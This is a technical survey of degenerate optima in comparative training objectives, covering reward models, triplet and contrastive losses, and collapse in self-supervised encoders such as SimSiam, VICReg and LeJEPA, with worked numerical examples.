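# Degenerate optima in comparative and contrastive training objectives

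## Training by comparison and what it leaves open

Engineers train a machine-learning model by adjusting it to lower a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs fall short. Many losses check each output against its own target, such as the correct label for a photograph. A comparative objective is a loss that has no such targets and depends only on differences or ratios between scores. For example, it can train a model to rank one answer above another, or to place two pictures closer together than another two. Engineers train some face-recognition systems this way, as well as most reward models, the networks that grade a chatbot's answers during its training.

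A degenerate optimum of a comparative objective is a solution that reaches the lowest loss, or approaches it without limit, but doesn't do what the objective's designers intended. An image network trained only to give matching pictures the same output can reach the lowest loss by giving every picture the same output. A language model trained to favour good answers over bad ones can reduce its loss while making good answers rarer, as long as bad answers become even rarer.

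### Where the comparisons come from

Absolute scores are hard to collect because raters use the same scale differently, and each rater's use of it changes over time. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) mentions one research group that collected ratings in seven sessions and then had to run eight more experiments to align the scales. Asking raters which of two items is better avoids most of these problems.

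Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured the difference between comparing and scoring. They set seven tasks on Amazon's crowd-work platform, with 100 people per task, and randomly assigned each person either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items. They then converted the numbers into rankings so that they could judge both groups in the same way. Comparing produced fewer errors on all seven tasks. The error rate for distances between cities was 17% with comparing and 46% with scoring, and for areas of circles it was 6% and 18%. Advertising taglines have no right answer, so the team counted disagreements instead and found little difference (29% against 31%). Comparing was also faster on every task, but the people who compared saw the questions in pairs and so probably gave fewer answers, which may explain part of the time saved.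 *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, reports that comparing saved about six seconds a page.

A single comparison records less information than a rating from 0 to 100, because it has only two possible values instead of about a hundred. In the analysis by Shah and colleagues, comparisons give a better final estimate than ratings only when the noise in the comparisons is low enough.

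Another reason to use comparisons with language models is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A typical record holds a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response (many papers write "chosen" for preferred). The label records only that the preferred response is better than the rejected one, so both may be wrong.

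Unlabelled data can supply comparisons without any human labelling. Cropping a photograph in two ways and shifting the colours produces two altered copies that belong together as a pair, and any other photograph in the collection can serve as a contrast. Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning*, trace a family of methods to this technique. These methods train an encoder, a network that turns an input into a list of numbers called its embedding. A negative example is a picture that the encoder learns to place far from a given picture.

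### Three losses

Reward models mostly learn through the Bradley-Terry model, an old assumption about contests. Each item has a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Write each strength as e raised to a score r, divide top and bottom by A's strength, and the chance becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, called the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For a preferred response with score r_w and a rejected one with score r_l, the loss is

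loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l).

The margin is the gap r_w − r_l. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that the gradient, the slope that determines which way the optimiser adjusts the model, carries a factor of 1 − σ(margin), so it also shrinks as the margin grows. Pairs that the model already separates well therefore contribute little to training. The formula doesn't need an absolute grade for either response, a convenience that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes.

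The triplet loss works on distances between embeddings. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, used it at Google to recognise faces. Each training example consists of a photograph, a second photograph of the same person and a third of somebody else. With d_same and d_other for the squared distances from the first embedding to the other two, the loss is

loss = max(0, d_same − d_other + α).

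Here α is the required margin, which the team set to 0.2. If d_same is 0.5 and d_other is 0.6, the loss is 0.1. Once d_other reaches 0.7, the loss is zero and the triplet stops affecting training.

The contrastive softmax loss, or InfoNCE, extends the comparison to many candidates at once. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced it at DeepMind. In their speech experiments the model hears part of a recording and has to pick out the true continuation from a set of N candidates, of which N − 1 are negative examples. It gives each candidate a score s. The softmax function then converts the scores to probabilities: raise e to each score and divide by the total, so that the results add up to one. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 after rounding. The loss is the negative logarithm of the true candidate's share:

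loss = −log( e^(s_true) / sum of e^(s_j) over all N candidates ).

With two candidates this is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss.

### Probabilities in a language model

A language model also uses a softmax at its output. At each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one), and softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which soon becomes tiny. For 100 tokens at 0.9 each, it is about 0.00003. Researchers therefore work with the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum, here about −10.5. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the answer.

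Preference training normally starts from a model that already works. Trainers keep a frozen copy, the reference model, and charge the new model a KL penalty, a cost that grows as its output distribution moves away from the copy's. To compute it, take the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, then average over answers, weighting each by its new probability. Suppose the reference model splits evenly between two answers. Moving to 90% and 10% gives a value of 0.37, and dropping one answer altogether gives 0.69. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model is then trained to maximise

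average reward − τ × KL,

where τ sets how strongly the penalty counts.

### Three questions for a comparative loss

To find what such a loss leaves open, we can ask which changes to the solution don't affect the loss, whether the loss reaches a minimum at a finite score or keeps decreasing without reaching one, and whether an easy feature or a constant satisfies it.

Adding the same number to both answers' scores leaves a reward model's loss unchanged. A reward model that scores two answers 5 and 3 predicts a win for the higher-scored one with probability 0.88, at a loss of 0.13. A model that scores them −95 and −97 makes the same prediction at the same loss, so the data cannot be used to choose between the two models. The shift can even differ from prompt to prompt, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns that a reward model is "not an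 absolute measurement device". InfoNCE has the same freedom, because a number added to every candidate's score cancels out in the softmax.

Whether this matters depends on how people use the scores. The order is enough to pick the best of five answers to one prompt. But a filter that blocks answers scoring below zero would let both answers through under the first model and neither under the second.

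Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings. The experts agreed more closely when they compared paintings than when they rated them (0.795 against 0.697 on Kendall's W, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the comparisons gave an order in arbitrary units. Two standard ways of converting them to a five-point scale differed by 0.28 points on average. The gap fell to 0.16 when the team anchored the scale to paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. An anchor is an added term, label or data point that fixes the absolute level, which comparisons leave undetermined. The team also studied image models trained on their own judgments. Training on majority-vote comparisons tracked the experts' ranking better than training on the model's raw scores (a rank correlation of 0.628 against 0.557), but it compressed the scores into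 a narrow band near the top.

Leaving the absolute level unconstrained does more harm in language models, because probabilities must add up to one. Suppose training takes the preferred response from 10% to 1% and the rejected one from 5% to 0.1%. The ratio between them rises from 2 to 10, so a loss based on that ratio improves. But the total probability of all other responses, which were not part of the comparison, grows from 85% to 98.9%. This is an example of margin gaming, which means widening the margin by means other than making the preferred item better or more likely.

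The Bradley-Terry loss can also keep decreasing forever. It never reaches zero, and if every label favours A over B, a larger margin always lowers it. If judges split, the best margin is finite (2, if A wins 88% of the time). *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows how this affects the language model. A unanimous preference calls for an infinite gap in reward, so the best policy never gives the rejected response, however large τ is. In the two-answer example, the penalty for dropping an answer is at most 0.69τ, while the reward gap has no limit. This can happen even if the preference isn't truly unanimous, because when 80% of people prefer A, a handful of labels may still all favour A.

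Other losses do reach a minimum. The triplet loss reaches zero once the required margin is met, but the margin constrains the encoder little unless something fixes the size of the embeddings. Doubling every embedding quadruples every squared distance, so an encoder that had the order right by a tiny amount could meet any margin just by scaling up its embeddings. Schroff and colleagues prevented this by holding every embedding to length 1. Azar and colleagues proposed IPO, a preference loss that penalises the squared distance from a target gap, and proved that it has a single best policy, at a finite gap.

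The crudest way to satisfy a loss is to output a constant, and all three formulas above rule this out. Scoring everything equally gives a loss of 0.69 under Bradley-Terry, α under the triplet loss and log N under InfoNCE, the same as blind guessing. Without negative examples, however, a constant is a perfect solution if the loss only requires matching pictures to agree. Researchers call it complete collapse when the encoder gives every input the same embedding. In the milder dimensional collapse, the embeddings differ but fill only a few of the available dimensions.

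Reliance on an easy feature is harder to spot, because the model does rank the training pairs correctly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters who favor familiar formats or concise answers when they are not paying close attention. Bradley-Terry scores can represent that habit perfectly, so the fitted reward includes it and ranks the wrong answer highest wherever the habit outweighs the raters' considered judgment. More data from the same raters would not help, because their labels would reflect the same habit.

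### Bad optima and bad training paths

A model can fail even if its loss has no degenerate optimum. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a network in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest at that point, and it can get stuck far from the best solution. If the solution with the lowest loss is itself bad, a stronger optimiser makes things worse and the loss needs to change. If training merely fails to reach a good solution, different examples or a different starting point may be enough.

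Schroff and colleagues found that training FaceNet on the hardest negative examples too early could collapse it to a constant encoder, even though that is far from optimal. A constant encoder has a loss of 0.2 on every triplet, while a good one has a loss close to zero. A collapsed model can't easily recover because when every distance is zero, the gradient of the squared distance is also zero, so gradient descent has no direction to follow.

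Training can also avoid a degenerate optimum that the loss allows. BYOL and SimSiam are image encoders that learn from matching pairs alone, so a constant output would minimize their loss, but they usually learn useful embeddings. Balestriero and colleagues report that researchers attribute this to an asymmetry between the two halves of the network and to the dynamics of training. Reward models have a similar, somewhat accidental protection. When the labels all favor one response, their optimal scores are infinite, but in practice training stops well short of them. Azar and colleagues consider this underfitting crucial to keeping the final language model close to its reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) loses this protection by training the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

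## Encoders trained only to agree: SimSiam, VICReg and LeJEPA

Image encoders that learn only from matching pairs have the simplest degenerate optimum. An encoder that outputs the same numbers for every image minimizes their loss.

Researchers test whether an encoder has learned anything by freezing it and training a linear classifier on its embeddings. This test, called linear evaluation, usually uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A constant encoder can do no better than guessing, which gives 0.1% accuracy.

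### Two branches and a stop-gradient

Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, started from a curious experiment at DeepMind. They trained one network to predict the outputs of another that had random weights and never changed. The random network scored 1.4% on linear evaluation, but the network that learned to predict it reached 18.8%. If copying a poor target gives a better encoder, the better encoder can serve as the next target. Their method, BYOL, does this continuously:

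1. Make two altered copies of a photograph, called views.
2. Pass the first view through the online network, which consists of an encoder, a small network called the projector and another called the predictor.
3. Pass the second view through the target network, which has its own encoder and projector but no predictor.
4. Scale both outputs to length 1 and take the squared distance between them as the loss. Then swap the views and repeat.
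5. Adjust the online network to lower the loss. Leave the target network out of this adjustment and move its weights slowly towards the online network's.

The last step follows the rule

new target weight = τ × old target weight + (1 − τ) × online weight,

where τ starts at 0.996, so the target network is a delayed and smoothed copy of the online one. After training, only the online encoder remains in use. BYOL reached 74.3% on ImageNet, slightly above the best earlier methods, which needed negative examples.

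Grill and colleagues never saw the full method collapse, although its loss allows collapse. In shorter runs, the full method scored 72.5%. It scored 0.2% without the predictor and 0.3% when the current online network replaced the slow copy.

At Facebook AI Research, Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, found that the slow copy is unnecessary. In their method, SimSiam, both views go through the same encoder, and one of the two embeddings then goes through a predictor. A stop-gradient applies to the other embedding, which means that the optimiser treats it as a fixed target and changes the encoder only through the branch with the predictor. With z₁ and z₂ for the two embeddings and p₁ and p₂ for the predictions made from them, the loss is

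loss = −½ cos(p₁, stop(z₂)) − ½ cos(p₂, stop(z₁)).

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so the lowest possible loss is −1.

Chen and He trained this network with and without the stop-gradient, keeping every other setting the same. They scaled each output to length 1 and measured the standard deviation of each of its numbers across photographs. Without the stop-gradient, the loss quickly fell to −1, its lowest possible value, but the standard deviation was zero and accuracy was 0.1%. With the stop-gradient, the standard deviation stayed near 1/√d (0.022 for their 2,048 dimensions), the value for outputs scattered evenly in all directions, and accuracy was 67.7%.

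Chen and He point out that chance-level accuracy alone doesn't prove collapse, because a run whose loss diverges can score just as badly. When they froze the predictor at random weights, accuracy was 1.5% but the loss stayed high, which is a different failure from collapse. Removing the predictor altogether did cause collapse. Without a predictor, the combined gradient from the two halves of the loss has the same direction as it would without a stop-gradient, but half the size. Batch normalisation rescales each number using its mean and spread over the batch. Removing it from the projector and predictor cut accuracy to 34.6% but didn't cause collapse.

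BYOL failed without its slow copy, while SimSiam works without one. An experiment by Grill and colleagues partly explains the difference. When they removed the copy but raised the predictor's learning rate, BYOL reached 66.5%. The copy seems to matter mainly because it gives the predictor time to keep up with the encoder.

### Why training moves away from the constant solution

BYOL's target network doesn't follow the gradient of the loss, so there is no particular reason for the two networks to settle at the loss's minimum. Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, made this argument precise for a model whose encoder and predictor are each a single matrix. They proved that without either the stop-gradient or the predictor, the encoder's weights shrink to zero as long as the pull towards zero doesn't fade away.

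With both in place, they simplified further by assuming data that vary equally in all directions and a symmetric predictor. The predictor then gradually lines up with the directions in which the embeddings vary, and each direction develops on its own. Let s be the variance of the embeddings along one direction and p the factor by which the predictor multiplies that direction. For SimSiam, their equation becomes

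rate of change of s = 2s × (p − (1 + v)p² − η),

where v is the variance that cropping and recolouring add, and η is the weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero.

With v = 0.25 and η = 0.05, the bracket is 0.15 at p = 0.4, so even a tiny variance grows. At p = 1, which is equivalent to having no predictor, the bracket is −0.30, so the variance shrinks and the encoder collapses. The variance also shrinks at p = 0.03, where the predictor is too weak to overcome the weight decay. The constant solution, s = 0, is an equilibrium in every case because the rate of change there is zero, but when the predictor has moderate strength, any small deviation from it grows.

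Growth in the predictor alone would not help, because engineers discard the predictor after training. Tian and colleagues proved that weight decay ties the encoder's weights to the predictor's, so the encoder also learns whatever the predictor learns. On STL-10, a smaller image collection, BYOL with a linear predictor scored 74.5% with weight decay and 70.6% without it.

The theory held up in a harder test on ImageNet, where the team calculated the predictor directly from the statistics of its inputs instead of training it. This version reached 72.4% accuracy, compared with 69.9% for a linear predictor trained in the usual way and 72.5% for BYOL's standard two-layer predictor. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) offers a competing explanation. It splits SimSiam's gradient into parts and argues that one part prevents collapse by pushing embeddings away from their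 average. In a mirrored version of SimSiam, which collapses, the corresponding part pushes embeddings towards that average.

*Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) extends the linear analysis to joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. A JEPA predicts the embedding of one view of the data from the embedding of another, for example a whole image from a partly hidden one, without reconstructing the pixels. The analysis starts from an almost constant encoder and, for each direction, divides the force that makes variance grow by the force that makes it shrink. If the ratio is above 1, the encoder escapes the almost constant state. The growing force is proportional to the predictor's strength and the shrinking force to its square, so an overly strong predictor causes collapse. In the example above, without weight decay, the ratio is 2 at p = 0.4 and 0.8 at p = 1.

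The team checked the boundary in more than 800 configurations on tabular data. In the group with the least masking, moving from weak to strong initial predictors cut normalised test accuracy from 0.872 to 0.586. In their model, the speed of the slow copy normally affects how fast an encoder escapes or collapses, but not which of the two happens. This explains why SimSiam can do without a slow copy.

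De Melo Costa and colleagues used the theory to design ResidualPred, a predictor that starts close to the identity, so at first it passes its input through almost unchanged. In one set of tabular experiments, the standard predictor ended with a loss of 0.000 and a test accuracy of 28.2%, while ResidualPred ended with a loss of 0.457 and an accuracy of 43.3%. Using ResidualPred differs from having no predictor because ResidualPred keeps learning. When the team froze it at its starting point in their image experiments, the encoder collapsed.

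### Making a constant output costly

The asymmetric methods leave the constant solution in the loss and rely on training to avoid it. VICReg changes the loss, and *VICRegL* (2022), a later extension, describes it as avoiding collapse "by design". It needs no stop-gradient and no predictor. In the form that *Radial-VCReg* (2026) writes out, the loss has three parts:

loss = a × invariance + b × variance + c × covariance.

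The invariance term is the mean squared distance between matching embeddings. The other two apply to each set of views separately. For a batch of N images with D-dimensional embeddings, they are

variance = average over dimensions j of max(0, 1 − std_j),

covariance = (1/D) × sum over all pairs i ≠ j of (C_ij)².

Here std_j is the standard deviation of the j-th number across the batch, and C_ij is the covariance between the i-th and j-th numbers. The pseudocode in *VICReg* (2021) adds 0.0001 to each variance before taking the square root, so a constant encoder has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a variance term of 0.99 for each set of views. The required standard deviation of 1 is a fixed reference for the spread of the embeddings.

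An encoder could meet the variance requirement by writing the same number into every dimension of an embedding. Suppose four images have the embeddings (1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−1, −1). Each dimension has a standard deviation of 1.15, so the variance term is zero. But the covariance term is 1.78 because the second number repeats the first. Both terms are zero for the embeddings (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1).

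Covariance measures only linear relationships. If embeddings are spread evenly around a circle of radius √2, each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and their covariance is zero, so VICReg's variance and covariance penalties are both zero here too. But a single angle determines both coordinates, so the two dimensions encode only one feature.

A badly designed safeguard against collapse can remove the signal that pulls paired embeddings together. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Huang, 2026) treats the two embeddings of a pair as draws from one joint Gaussian distribution. The loss term meant to pull them together measures squared distances relative to the covariance. If that covariance is computed from the same batch, the average is always the number of dimensions, whatever the encoder does. In one dimension, for example, the values 1 and −1 have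 a mean square and a variance of 1, and the values 10 and −10 have a mean square and a variance of 100, so the ratio is 1 in both cases. Huang calls this the Mahalanobis Trace Trap. One proposed remedy replaces the batch statistics with learned reference points.

### LeJEPA's Gaussian target

By 2025, JEPAs were usually trained with several safeguards, each with its own settings. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) compare the search for these safeguards to Whac-A-Mole. They propose that embeddings whose future uses are unknown should follow an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction.

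The proofs compare embeddings that contain the same features and have the same total variance. A linear predictor later fitted to these embeddings by least squares has the most stable coefficients when the embeddings' variance is equal in all directions. In two dimensions, the coefficients' total variance is proportional to 1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the embeddings' variances along the two axes. Variances of 1 and 1 give 2, while 1.8 and 0.2 give about 5.6. If the fit penalizes large coefficients, any set of unequal variances produces more bias than equal variances would on at least one task.

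A theorem about two kinds of nonlinear predictor, both of which average the labels of nearby examples, explains why the embeddings should be Gaussian and not just have equal variances. Under a fixed total variance and some smoothness conditions, the isotropic Gaussian is the only distribution that minimises these predictors' bias. All of these results describe the distribution the embeddings should have, and a separate term in the loss has to move them towards it.

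That term is SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation). It picks a random direction and projects every embedding in the batch onto it, which leaves one number x per image. It then compares those numbers with a standard bell curve through the characteristic function φ(t), the average of e^(itx) over the batch. For a standard Gaussian this function is e^(−t²/2), so the penalty for one direction is

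∫ w(t) × |φ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² dt,

where the weight w(t) keeps the integral finite. If every embedding is zero, φ(t) is 1 everywhere. At t = 2 the Gaussian value is 0.135, so the squared gap is 0.75 and the penalty is large. SIGReg repeats the test in many random directions. A theorem by Cramér and Wold justifies this: if the projections onto all directions are standard Gaussians, the whole cloud is an isotropic Gaussian.

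LeJEPA adds SIGReg to the usual agreement loss, with one weight to balance them and no stop-gradient or slow copy. Balestriero and LeCun tested it on more than 60 architectures and more than ten datasets, and report stable training up to a model with 1.8 billion parameters. A large vision transformer reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet. The training loss tracked accuracy closely, which would let engineers choose between models without labels. On a set of galaxy images, encoders trained on the galaxies themselves beat encoders trained at much larger scale on ordinary photographs.

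### Empty dimensions that pass the test

The Cramér-Wold theorem requires the full distribution's projections onto every direction, whereas training uses a limited batch. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, looked for degenerate batches that SIGReg would accept. They took batches of 256 embeddings with 64 dimensions, confined them to fewer dimensions and adjusted them to lower the penalty. At 48 dimensions, SIGReg accepted every batch as Gaussian and gave it a lower penalty than any batch of true Gaussian samples. At 32 dimensions, it still accepted 90%.

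Testing more directions didn't help because the number of directions affects neither the size of the effect being tested for nor the random variation that hides it. If embeddings fill r of d dimensions evenly, their variance differs from one random direction to another. The size of that effect is 2(d − r) / (r(d + 2)), or 0.010 for r = 48 and d = 64. A true Gaussian sample of n images also shows random variation of about 2/n, which is 0.008 for 256 images and too close to 0.010 to tell apart. With 1,024 images the random variation falls to 0.002, and SIGReg does reject the batches with 48 dimensions.

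Das and Chaudhari built these batches by hand, so the batches prove only that the loophole exists. Throughout LeJEPA training, however, the measured effective number of dimensions stayed well below the number available, which suggests that the loophole matters in practice.

They also argue that the Gaussian target is wrong. In an isotropic Gaussian, an embedding's length is independent of its direction, but the agreement loss works against this independence. If all views of an image have embeddings of the same length, the image adds its squared length times the disagreement between the views' directions to the loss. Suppose a clear image has a disagreement of 0.1, an ambiguous one has 0.5, and one embedding must have length 1 and the other length 2. The total loss is 0.9 if the clear image gets the longer embedding and 2.1 if the ambiguous one does. Ambiguous images therefore get shorter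 embeddings, and since they tend to lie between categories, length depends on direction.

The proposed replacement, PolarReg, matches the lengths of the embeddings and the angles between them to those of an isotropic Gaussian, but lets lengths and angles depend on each other. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 categories, an early version that also enforced independence scored 79.98%, against 78.92% for SIGReg. Dropping the independence requirement raised this to 81.00%, and the final PolarReg reached 82.42%. On the full ImageNet, a mid-sized encoder trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) scored 75.5% with PolarReg and 72.1% with LeJEPA.

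The disagreement with Balestriero and LeCun is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Embeddings that meet both of PolarReg's targets still have nearly equal variance in all directions, which is largely what the argument from linear predictors requires. PolarReg gives up the exact Gaussian shape, which the theorem about nonlinear predictors supports. Das and Chaudhari reply that a guarantee for unknown tasks guards against the worst case, while natural tasks have structure that an encoder can exploit.

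This work seems to weaken LeJEPA's claim to simplicity, because its accuracy on ImageNet-100 varied by up to 7.7 points depending on the one weight that engineers have to choose. The principled penalties also have not overtaken the older heuristics on accuracy. With the same mid-sized architecture and 400 epochs of training, PolarReg reached 76.7%, while DINO and iBOT, which rely on those heuristics, reached 78.2% and 79.8%.

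### Collapse behind the projector

SIGReg usually acts on the output of the projector, but the encoder has to supply the information. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SADL*, studied what happens between the encoder and the projector in world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will change after an action so that a robot can plan. They trained a world model called LeWorldModel on four control tasks at once, with ten random seeds.

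With SIGReg, five of the ten runs collapsed and the other five were degraded. The team called a run collapsed if differences between inputs made up less than 5% of the energy (mean squared size) of the encoder's output, and degraded if they made up 5% to 50%. The rest of the energy came from a component that was the same for every input. These runs used a fast routine for attention, the operation by which the network combines parts of its input. Without SIGReg, all ten runs collapsed under this routine, so the penalty helped. With SIGReg and another routine for the same calculation, none of the ten runs collapsed but all were degraded.

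After one epoch, differences between inputs made up about 35% of the energy in the projector's output but only 3 to 4% of the energy in the encoder's. Batch normalisation in the projector causes this gap by subtracting the batch average. Adding the same vector to every encoder output therefore doesn't change the projector's output, much as adding a constant to every score doesn't change a reward model's loss. SIGReg and the prediction loss have no gradient in that direction, so they can't shrink the component that all the encoder's outputs share.

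SADL adds a penalty directly on the encoder. It computes a demand q, which is high when the projector's output is varied and satisfies SIGReg. It also computes a supply k, which is the lower of two scores, one for how varied the encoder's output is and one for how much of that variation reaches the projector's output. The penalty is the square of log(q/k) when q exceeds k, and zero otherwise. For example, a demand of 0.8 and a supply of 0.2 give a penalty of 1.9.

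All ten runs with SADL ended normally. After one epoch, success on the control tasks was 65.0%, up from 31.9% with SIGReg alone. On INTACT, another world model, success rose from 45.8% to 95.4%. Most of the gain seems to come from constraining the encoder at all. VCReg, which also penalizes the encoder but doesn't compare supply and demand, reached 94.8% on INTACT at its best setting, close to SADL's 95.4%, and all 15 of its runs ended normally. SADL was less sensitive to its weight, and its worst run reached 91.2%, compared with 87.4% for VCReg. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs where the baseline was already healthy, SADL made no clear difference.

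### What effective rank measures

Researchers often check for collapse with the effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions the embeddings really use. To compute it, put the embeddings in a table with one row per image and find the table's singular values, which measure how strongly the rows extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Divide each singular value by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. Then

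effective rank = exp( −sum of p_i × log p_i ).

For four dimensions with singular values 10, 10, 10 and 10, the shares are all 0.25 and the effective rank is 4. For 10, 10, 0 and 0, the effective rank is 2. For 37, 1, 1 and 1, it is 1.4, even though all four values are nonzero.

The formula uses only the shares, so it ignores the absolute size of the variation. Suppose every embedding is about 100 units long and the embeddings differ from their average only by rounding errors. After the average is subtracted, all four singular values might be 0.001, and the effective rank is again 4. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, the encoders that collapsed completely without SIGReg had an effective rank of 69.4, higher than the 52.7 of the healthy encoders trained with SADL. The team marks the 69.4 as numerical noise. They also compared the variation with the total energy, which reveals the collapse.

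Effective rank also doesn't measure what the dimensions contain. De Melo Costa and colleagues briefly trained JEPAs on ImageNet to compare SIGReg with their own predictor, ResidualPred. The effective ranks were almost the same, at 186 with SIGReg and 189 with ResidualPred, but accuracy was 29.2% and 31.7% respectively. They conclude that on images a high effective rank is necessary for good accuracy but not sufficient.

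### Varied embeddings that omit the effects of actions

A world model can keep its embeddings varied and still lose information a robot needs. *AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes encoders that preserve a scene's appearance but not how different actions would change it. Backgrounds and lighting persist from one moment to the next, so they are easy to predict, and encoding them directly lowers the loss. The effect of a push depends on the object's position and the push's direction, and gives a weaker training signal.

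VICReg and SIGReg can't detect this loss, because they depend only on the embeddings in a batch, not on the actions that led to them. If the scenes are diverse, an encoder that records only their appearance can produce embeddings with the right variance, no correlations and a Gaussian distribution.

Qiao and colleagues added a small network that predicts which action the robot took from the change between two embeddings. Because the recorded action is a fixed target, the encoder must keep the action's effects for the network to predict it. In a second stage, they added noise to some input images and trained the model to make the same predictions from these as from clean ones. Discarding information would also make the predictions agree, so they froze the small network and kept its loss active to prevent this shortcut.

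On TwoRoom, a navigation task, the correlation between predicted and physical differences among actions rose from 0.35 to 0.53. On PushT, where the robot pushes a block into place, the success rate with noisy images rose from 15.3% to 81.5%. Some of that improvement was to be expected, because the second stage trained on weaker noise of the same kind. The rise from 14.0% to 62.0% under a shift in colour saturation is better evidence, because training included no such shift.

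Whether a JEPA can recover the true state of a scene depends on the actions in its data. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, consider a scene governed by d hidden variables, such as positions and speeds. An encoder may learn mixtures of these variables that predict just as well as the variables themselves. They prove that an encoder recovers each variable separately, up to order and scale of measurement, under three main conditions: the observations determine the hidden state, training reaches the global minimum of a loss that also rewards varied embeddings, and the data include at least 2d + 1 actions that affect the variables in sufficiently different ways.

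The reward for variety in that theorem is the entropy of the embeddings, which is hard to estimate in many dimensions. Liu and colleagues' practical version replaces the entropy with a contrastive term that uses other outcomes in the batch as negative examples.

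## Encoders trained with negative examples: FaceNet and SimCLR

Negative examples penalize a constant encoder. Its loss equals the margin α on every triplet (0.2 in FaceNet) and log N under the contrastive softmax loss with N candidates.

SimCLR, an influential 2020 method for training image encoders, uses the softmax loss. It makes two views of every photograph in a batch, and the encoder has to pick out each view's partner from all the other views. A candidate's score is the cosine between its embedding and the given view's embedding, divided by a temperature τ. A batch of 1,024 photographs gives each view 2,047 candidates, so a constant encoder has a loss of log 2,047, or about 7.6. If partners had a cosine of 1 and all other pairs a cosine of 0, the loss at τ = 0.2 would be about 2.7.

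A constant embedding is therefore a poor solution, but training can still end at one. An encoder can also reach a low loss with embeddings that omit much of the images' content.

### Hard negatives in FaceNet

The encoder learns nothing from triplets that already satisfy the margin, as most randomly chosen ones do, so Schroff and colleagues had to select useful ones. The obvious choice for each query photograph is the hardest negative, which is the photograph of a different person with the embedding closest to the query's. They looked for it within batches of about 1,800 faces, but selecting it could collapse the encoder early in training. They gave no reason for the collapse, though one follows from the loss.

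Imagine that a change in the weights multiplies every distance by c. As long as a triplet's loss is above zero, it becomes

loss = c² × (d_same − d_other) + α.

An untrained encoder scatters the embeddings of one person's photographs, so among well over a thousand other faces, at least one is probably closer to the query than the matching photograph is. If the squared distances are d_same = 0.64 and d_other = 0.01, the loss is 0.83. Reducing c lowers the loss towards 0.2, so gradient descent tends to draw all the embeddings together. (FaceNet's embeddings have length 1, so they would gather around one point on a sphere.) The gradients on individual embeddings add to this tendency, because the gradient of a squared distance is twice the distance. The distances here are 0.8 and 0.1, so the loss pulls the matching photograph in with a strength of 1.6 and pushes the negative away with a strength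 of only 0.2.

Schroff and colleagues avoided the problem with semi-hard negatives, which lie farther from the query than the matching photograph does but still inside the margin:

d_same < d_other < d_same + α.

For these triplets, d_same − d_other is negative, so shrinking all distances raises the loss. For example, if d_same is 0.64 and d_other is 0.74, the loss is 0.1, and a collapse would double it to 0.2. FaceNet reached 99.63% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person.

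Semi-hard selection has drawbacks. *Deep Metric Learning via Facility Location* (2016) points out that FaceNet needed very large batches to find enough suitable negatives, and that such batches strain a GPU's memory. The rule also skips the encoder's worst mistakes, where it places a stranger's face closer than another image of the same person. According to *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* (2022), the more stable ways of selecting triplets tend to perform worse in practice.

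Wrong labels can also cause collapse. The same paper cites a proof by Levi and colleagues that if the labels are random, the best solution to the triplet loss is collapsed. To see why, suppose d_same − d_other is 0.5 in half of the triplets and −0.5 in the other half. The losses are then 0.7 and 0, an average of 0.35, while a constant encoder has a loss of 0.2 on every triplet. Only a few labels in a real collection are wrong, but a search for the hardest negatives tends to find them. Schroff and colleagues gave this as a reason not to search the whole training set, since mislabelled and badly photographed faces would dominate the results.

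### Dimensional collapse in SimCLR

Negatives push embeddings apart but can still leave some of the available dimensions almost unused. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs, collected its 128-dimensional embeddings of the validation images and computed the singular values of the embeddings' covariance matrix. Some of the 128 values were practically zero, so the embeddings hardly varied in those directions.

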